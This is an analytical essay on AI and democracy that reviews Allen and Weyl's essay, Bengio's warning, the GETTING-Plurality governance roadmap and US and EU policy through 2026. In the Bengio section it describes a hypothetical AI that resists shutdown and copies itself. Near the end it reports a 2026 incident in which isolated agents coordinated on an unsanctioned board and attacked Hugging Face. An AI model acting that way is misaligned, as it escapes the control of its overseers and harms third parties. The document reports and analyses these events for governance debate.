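Allen and Weyl (2024) brought these concerns together in *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*. They argue that generative AI threatens democracy in two opposite ways, which they call collapse and singularity.

Collapse is the failure of the systems through which people exercise democratic rights. A fair election, for example, needs an accurate list of voters. Officials identify people by their bodies, what they know and what they have. AI makes it easy to imitate faces and voices and copy documents, so officials may rely more on secrets. But AI can also work out secrets from scraps of public information. Allen and Weyl observe that Sherlock Holmes could easily guess which primary school somebody attended, and ask what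 happens when anyone can afford a digital Holmes. Americans already give out their Social Security numbers so often that the numbers are no longer secret, yet institutions still use them to identify people.

Privacy fails in the same way. Skilled analysts could uncover most of what people hide, but they are rare and expensive, which protects dissidents until a government can automate the work. Finally, content tailored to each person leaves citizens with fewer facts in common, which makes it harder for them to act together. In Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, the lower classes get entertaining digital content while the rulers all read the same printed newspaper.

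The point about identity is the strongest because it depends only on forgery getting cheaper, but it has limits. According to the essay, individual biometric checks and physical keys that nobody can copy should hold up, which suggests that voting in person is safer than registering online. The claim about common facts needs evidence of how people respond to tailored content, which a novel can't supply.

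Allen and Weyl use "singularity" for any extreme concentration of power, whether in a company, a class of engineers, an autocratic state or a machine. The word usually means the point at which machine intelligence outruns human control. Their main example is OpenAI, which then had a few hundred employees and tens of billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors. They compare it with the Manhattan Project, which had a similar budget after inflation but over a thousand times as many workers. The project also had one narrow goal, building the first atomic bombs, and then closed, whereas OpenAI wants its technology in most parts of the economy. A few engineers can directly change how a widely used model behaves, while even a dictator has to work through layers of officials.

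The two dangers are hard to address together. A government could limit forgery by restricting AI to a few approved companies, but that would concentrate power. It could spread power by encouraging open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, but that would also help forgers. Autocracies have an easier task because they only need to prevent chaos.

### Using AI to repair democracy

Allen and Weyl reject two common responses as insufficient. "Retreat" means relying less on digital communication, which would leave the field to autocracies. "Containment" means detecting and labeling AI content, for example with watermarks, but stopping malicious users this way would need worldwide cooperation, and containment rules tend to leave development to a few companies. They prefer "mobilization", which means using AI and cryptography to strengthen democratic institutions, and they apply it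 to identity, media and political voice.

For identity, they recommend methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove one fact and reveal nothing else. A voter could show that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. Estonia already offers its public services through a secure online system, with legal penalties for misusing people's data.

For media, the paper points to vTaiwan and to Polis, a similar system that dozens of local bodies in Western countries use. Participants write short statements about an issue and rate one another's. The software groups people with similar ratings, then picks out statements that opposing groups both support. The paper acknowledges that such systems are immature and assume good faith, which will become less realistic as more people use them.

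To strengthen political voice, they want AI to help many people take part in detailed discussions and to report the results to decision-makers. They would begin outside government, because officials tend to defend existing arrangements. Anthropic, for example, used Polis to revise the written principles for its model Claude, which greatly reduced a bias against people with disabilities.

The identity proposals are practical, as Estonia shows, but the response to concentrated power is weak. Allen and Weyl are reassured that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic care about legitimacy as well as profit. But voluntary consultation does not meet Allen's own standard of non-domination, because a company that consults the public can still ignore what people say.

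*AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly to this kind of remedy. It argues that scholars of AI and democracy put too much weight on deliberation and should study lasting groups and how they shape collective behavior. Polis can find a compromise, but getting officials to adopt it takes a group like a party or a union.

### Bengio's rogue AI

The *Journal of Democracy* had published a very different warning a few months earlier. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023), a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, also fears concentrated power. He worries that licensing rules and limits on open-source models could give a few laboratories too much of it. But he is equally concerned that people could lose control of AI. A system that acquired the goal of preserving itself would resist being shut down, might copy itself to other computers, and could even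 try to control or eliminate humans.

Since regulation may fail, Bengio wants a "Plan B" in which nonprofit laboratories in several democracies would build safe AI systems able to defeat rogue ones. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories. The laboratories would share discoveries with one another but keep many of them secret, so that attackers could not learn to get around the defenses. If one country turned autocratic or one laboratory lost control of its system, the others would have AI of similar strength.

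Allen and Weyl mention self-replicating machines but see no real difference between rule by machines and rule by a small elite. They are right about self-government, because the public loses power either way, but the two dangers call for different defenses. Courts and voters can restrain executives, while a system that resists shutdown needs technical controls, which better identity documents and online deliberation would not supply. Bengio's plan is more complete because it addresses both dangers. Its weak point is secrecy, because citizens would find it hard to supervise laboratories that held some of the world's most powerful AI and could not explain their work in public.

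The two camps have been in contact since. Bengio spoke alongside Schneier at an event for the Collective Intelligence Project's *Building the Field of Democratic AI*, where he said that "democracy is about sharing power".

### Allen's public commentary

Before the essay came out, Allen made a simpler case to newspaper readers. In a *Washington Post* column of April 26, 2023, which AlterNet's *'I'm worried': Harvard professor explains why AI technology could imperil democracy* (2023) quotes at length, she wrote that social media had already damaged a safeguard in the US Constitution. The framers expected distance to keep dangerous factions apart, but people with extreme views can now find one another online. She wrote that generative AI would help bad actors spread misinformation faster. She thought a healthy democracy could govern the technology but doubted that America's was ready.

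In *Prof. Allen*, a later interview with Gultasli, Allen goes further than the 2024 essay. She calls for a bill of rights against the powers of AI and for "trust-busting" like that which broke up American monopolies in the early twentieth century. The essay warned that promoting competition through open-source models could weaken democracies against autocratic rivals. Breaking up the leading American companies might carry the same risk, but she does not address this.

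The essay proposed starting with experiments outside formal politics, but Allen now says that the United States must first reduce the influence of money and restore voting rights. Until then, she argues, people allied with the technology companies will decide the rules. This fits her theory of democracy, but it could make AI policy wait for reforms that take decades. Her example of Europe, which has passed privacy and AI laws, shows that working institutions can regulate the companies, but it doesn't show what Americans should do in the meantime.

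Allen also expects people to stop trusting what they see online and rely on those they know personally. She and Weyl had rejected a similar retreat, though here she offers it as a prediction. She wants society to judge new AI systems by whether they strengthen or weaken human judgment, and says "the hard question" is how to tell the difference.

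## The plan for governing AI and what governments did, 2023 to 2026

The research network also answered at least four US federal requests for comment between 2023 and 2025. In January 2024, six of its members published their fullest plan, "A Roadmap for Governing AI".

### Comments to federal agencies

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was preparing a national AI strategy in 2023 and invited comments until July 7 through its *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The GETTING-Plurality Research Network sent three memos, which it summarizes in *GETTING-Plurality Comments to White House OSTP on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*. One explained how AI could help or harm democracy. Another, on national security, sorted AI systems by level of hazard and suggested how to organize their regulation. The network wrote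 the third, on growth and jobs, with New America.

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that developed guidance on testing AI, drafted advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The GETTING-Plurality Research Network replied in its *GETTING-Plurality Public Comment on U.S. AI Safety Institute Guidance*. The network welcomed the principle that developers should deal with risks before releasing a model, but objected that the draft let them decide how much risk was acceptable. It argued that market pressure would lead many of them to underrate the danger. It wanted developers to publish, early in a project, criteria that could justify a release or act as a "tripwire" to block or reverse one. It also asked for advice on open-source models, protection for whistleblowers before release as well as after, and rapid reports of misuse to the authorities.

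The tone changed when Donald Trump returned to office. Responding to his planned AI Action Plan, the GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025) asked him to keep the AI Safety Institute, build publicly owned computing power and lead the creation of global safety standards. It also wanted developers of high-risk applications to assess risks and test their systems against attack, and said this should be compulsory in some cases. It was more cautious about broader domestic regulation, asking officials to "consider whether a regulatory framework is necessary".

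The GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025) again asked for public computing in its response to a separate request on federal research. It also asked for studies of how well AI models reason about ethics, and for new social media designs in case Congress ended Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what users post. Allen told Gultasli that a platform's ranking algorithm makes editorial decisions, and that the law should therefore treat it as it treats a newspaper's editors.

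Neither 2025 response mentions licensing AI laboratories, which the Roadmap had proposed a year earlier. Allen still recommended it in 2025 on *PolicyCast*, a Harvard Kennedy School podcast. The network probably left licensing out of its responses because the new administration wanted fewer rules.

### Four propositions

The Roadmap reuses parts of the 2023 memos. Allen and colleagues published the final version in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2025, with Omoaholo Omoakhalen as a seventh author. According to its abstract, it has seventeen recommendations, one more than the preprint lists.

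The preprint first compares how governments approach AI. China requires generative AI to reflect socialist values. The European Union sorts uses of AI by risk, Britain relies on its existing regulators, and Japan hopes AI will help with problems such as an aging population. The United States combines individual rights with national security and economic competition. Allen and colleagues think the democracies' rules protect individuals but give little guidance on what kind of technology a society should want. They fill the gap with power-sharing liberalism, in four propositions:

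1. Technology should advance human flourishing.
2. Flourishing requires individual autonomy, which includes both negative and positive liberties.
3. Autonomy requires democratic governance, because people live under shared rules and need a chance to shape them.
4. Autonomy also requires material means, including a productive place in the economy.

An AI system that made everyone richer but left all the important decisions to its owner would fail this test. The first proposition gives a regulator little to work with, though few people would reject it. A companion chatbot, for example, might relieve one user's loneliness and deepen another's, and the paper offers no way to measure the overall effect on flourishing. The third proposition is more useful because a regulator could check, for instance, whether the people affected by a system had any say in adopting it, which a review of privacy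 and discrimination would not cover.

### Two kinds of risk in a bail hearing

The Roadmap distinguishes between capability risk, which comes from what an AI system can do, and interaction risk, which comes from how its use affects the people and institutions around it. Its example is software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants on bail.

Suppose the software is trained on past arrests to estimate how likely each defendant is to be arrested again. If the police arrested Black people more often than white people for the same behavior, the software will overestimate the danger from Black defendants, and judges who follow it will jail more of them. This is a capability risk, and testers can look for it by comparing the software's errors across groups before a court buys it.

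Even if the developers remove the bias completely, busy judges may still come to accept the score without much thought. Defendants then face a decision that nobody in the courtroom can fully explain, and the public may lose respect for the courts. This is an interaction risk, and better software could make it worse, because judges would have more reason to defer to it. Finding it means watching the court, for example by recording how often judges depart from the score and whether they give reasons.

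The two are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The bias in the software came from earlier policing, but it harms nobody until a judge uses the score. Still, the distinction shows why testing a model in a laboratory is not enough. On *PolicyCast*, Allen said existing institutions could manage AI in criminal justice if they hired people who understood it, audited tools in advance and tracked them through a pilot phase.

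### Six tasks for government

The preprint gives governments six tasks and attaches proposals to each:

- **Reduce harm.** Existing agencies would enforce the laws on discrimination, labor and consumer protection, and an AI regulator would coordinate them.
- **Keep control of new capabilities.** The regulator would license frontier laboratories, which build the most advanced models. The Department of Energy would invest in public computing power.
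- **Stop bad actors.** Governments would share information about security incidents and support tools that show whether content is authentic.
- **Pursue public goods.** Public money would pay for useful research that companies have little reason to fund.
- **Train and recruit people.** Agencies would include staff trained in ethics, and universities with many technical graduates would expect them to do national service at some point.
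- **Strengthen democracy.** States would adopt new voting rules, and governments and philanthropists would pay for digital tools that give citizens a voice.

The preprint calls for a "free-standing" regulator in one place but gives the job to the Department of Commerce in another.

The preprint's most demanding proposal is licensing. A laboratory would need a license to work on models that it expected to have new capabilities. It would have to test them during training and before and after release, keep them secure, and meet set criteria before releasing them. Developers of low-risk apps would classify their own products, and the regulator would audit a sample. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023 (the preprint's text says October 10), required companies to report on their most powerful models to the Department of Commerce but did not let the department refuse permission.

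A license costs a large company a smaller share of its income than it costs a small one, so licensing could increase the concentration of power that Allen and Weyl feared. The Roadmap also recommends antitrust enforcement, but does not explain how the regulator should balance the two aims. Public computing is easier to defend, because officials who depend on a company's computers to test its models cannot be fully independent of that company.

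The voting proposals are less directly about AI. Under ranked-choice voting, people list candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those votes to each voter's next choice. Candidates want to be the second choice of their rivals' supporters, so they have a reason to avoid vicious attacks. Allen and colleagues hope this would also reduce demand for toxic AI-generated campaign material. This may deter candidates, but it would not deter foreign governments or trolls who only want to cause trouble.

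The paper proposes a global accord with two commitments. Governments would not be the first to use generative models against civilians or digital infrastructure, and nobody would release such models as open source without regulation. The paper's suggested templates are the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and reviews whether countries follow them.

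In the paper's fuller version, the pledge against first use covers only civilians in other countries, and states keep control over AI inside their own borders. An autocracy could sign it and go on using AI to watch and punish its own citizens. These limits may be necessary to get such governments to join, but they are hard to reconcile with a theory based on freedom from domination.

### Present harms and extreme risks

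People who work on AI policy have long disagreed about whether to focus on present harms, such as biased software and poor working conditions, or on preventing disasters caused by very capable AI. Allen and colleagues call this a false choice. They see it as "an organizational problem" that governments can solve by assigning present harms to existing agencies and emerging harms to a new agency or task force.

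There is a good case for this. Governments already inspect restaurants and prepare for pandemics, using different offices and experts for each. Some measures also serve both purposes, since a duty to test models and report incidents can reveal discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. Before the Roadmap appeared, two groups with different priorities, the youth organization Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for warning about extinction, published *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). It asked Congress for policies that would address current and future harms together. The Collective Intelligence Project, an ally of the network, also considers both kinds of work necessary.

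But governments that divide the work among offices still have to decide how much each office gets. Few people can evaluate advanced models, and those checking whether a model can help someone make biological weapons cannot audit welfare software at the same time. Legislators have limited time too. Protection against an extreme risk has to come before there is proof, so it competes for attention with present harms, which already have victims and evidence, even when nobody opposes addressing either.

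Open-source release requires a more direct choice, which no arrangement of agencies could settle. Public models help with present harms and concentrated power by letting outside researchers look for bias and small companies compete. But if a public model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall the copies. The preprint opposes unregulated release, though it notes that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organized a statement arguing that openness improves safety. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* took a similar position to the preprint, arguing that "democratizing AI" means sharing its benefits widely and does not require frontier developers to open-source their models. On this question, the Roadmap sides with the people most worried about extreme risks.

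The answer also depends on how likely disaster is. The Roadmap says writers on extreme risk have "taken cues from science fiction" and tend to put "far-out and low likelihood" catastrophes first. A modest task force may be enough if that is right, but if disaster is fairly likely, governments might need to slow AI development, which would affect every other goal in the paper.

Events in 2026 make the dismissive description hard to defend. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training of its most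 capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access.

The two events show that AI systems can escape their developers' restrictions and act together in ways nobody approved, which many people still treated as speculation in 2024. Neither event was a catastrophe, and neither establishes how likely one is. The break-in harmed a company and was also evidence about a larger danger. This supports the Roadmap's view that present harms and the larger danger belong together, but weakens its view that the larger danger is remote. The break-in also supports licensing that starts during training, because the agents responsible were being tested and a rule about public release would not have applied to them.

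### Laws, delays and votes

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting requirement that the Roadmap had proposed building on. His action plan and orders of July 2025 aimed to speed up AI development, ease permitting for new infrastructure and promote exports, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). They also barred the government from buying AI tools it considers ideologically biased. The plan did support shared computing for researchers and gave the AI Safety Institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a role in testing frontier models. But it encouraged open-source release, which the Roadmap had proposed restricting.

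The European Union's AI Act came closer to the Roadmap. Allen and colleagues had criticized an earlier draft for having no strategy for new dangers from more powerful systems. The final Act partly addressed this by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its rules for present harms, which cover many high-risk uses including hiring, public benefits and the courts, were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment then postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

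The United States still has no federal license for frontier laboratories. In 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up classified tests of frontier AI and a process for choosing "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that there are no established criteria for being a trusted partner, so nobody can properly judge who qualifies.

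Outside evaluation has grown mainly through agreements with the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This lets evaluators see much more than they could when the Roadmap appeared. But companies can withdraw access they grant voluntarily, and the Roadmap called for public agencies to do this work with their own computers.

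States have been more active, and all 50 considered AI measures in 2025. A California law passed that year requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, protects whistleblowers, and begins planning for a public computing cluster. These provisions resemble several of the network's requests.

Voters have mostly rejected the election reforms. In November 2024, ranked-choice voting lost in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon, and nonpartisan primaries lost in Arizona, Montana and South Dakota. Washington, D.C., adopted ranked-choice voting, and Alaska kept it by fewer than a thousand votes. These results are a serious problem for Allen's more recent position that democratic reform has to come before effective AI regulation.

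### Evidence of influence

Several governments have done things the network recommended, but there is little evidence that the network influenced them. The 2023 memos came out a few months before Biden's executive order, so they could have affected it. One reason to doubt that they did is that the Roadmap criticizes the order for overlooking risks to democratic and political stability, the subject of one of the three memos.

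The AI Safety Institute's guidance matches the network's requests more closely. Its second draft, in January 2025, added advice on open models, as the network had asked, but other commenters had asked for the same thing, so the change can't be credited to the network alone. The action plan is even weaker evidence of the network's influence, because the government received more than 8,000 comments on it, according to Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape*.

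Members have had some direct contact with policymakers. Stanger testified on Section 230 to a House subcommittee in April 2024, while co-directing the network. Tantum Collins, who listed the network and the center as his affiliation, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) with Siddarth and researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That paper discussed licensing six months before the Roadmap, and Collins later commented on the Roadmap's drafts. The idea of licensing therefore circulated among people who knew one another, and the network was one of several groups promoting it.

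The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation lists no members or alumni who currently hold government posts, though the list would not show earlier service. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, discussed the Roadmap's criticism of existing rules at length for clients and other readers.

The center's COVID-19 plan proposed a testing board, and a board of the same name later appeared in a presidential order, but no federal policy draws so clearly on the center's AI work.

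### Seminars and later work

The network's meetings brought its members together with critics and officials. Allen presented the Roadmap at a workshop where Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who works on the ethics of technology, commented on it. The Ash Center has a recording, titled *GETTING-Plurality — "A Roadmap for Governing AI"*. The network also held a Summit on AI and Democracy, with short talks and group discussions on governing AI and on giving the public more say in its development. The Ash Center lists Beerbohm, the Safra Center's new director, among the presenters, so he kept some contact with the network after it moved.

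A later meeting, recorded in the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Conference on the Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, led to a collection of essays on power and the public interest. Allen has also moderated a workshop on citizen assemblies, groups of residents who study an issue and make recommendations. According to InnovateUS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the workshop covered how AI could help select participants, support small-group discussions and summarize complex policy material.

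The lab's research in 2025 and 2026 has been more practical than the Roadmap. *Crocodile Tears*, by Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu, proposes judging AI models on moral expertise, sensitivity to moral issues, coherence and transparency. The title refers to the problem that a model can produce the right moral language and still be unreliable when it has to act. Another study surveys how Massachusetts towns and cities use technology to deliver services and involve residents. The lab has also published introductions to public AI and Section 230, a case study of digital identity in Taiwan, and reports on AI in the 2026 midterm elections.

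Much of this work is aimed at states and cities. On *PolicyCast*, Allen urged governors to create offices that use AI to make government more open and accountable, as a counterpart to the Trump administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency. California runs Engaged California, the country's first state-run program of public deliberation, and a new law is meant to make the program last, according to the Ash Center. The law gives residents a regular way to discuss public decisions, which officials still make.
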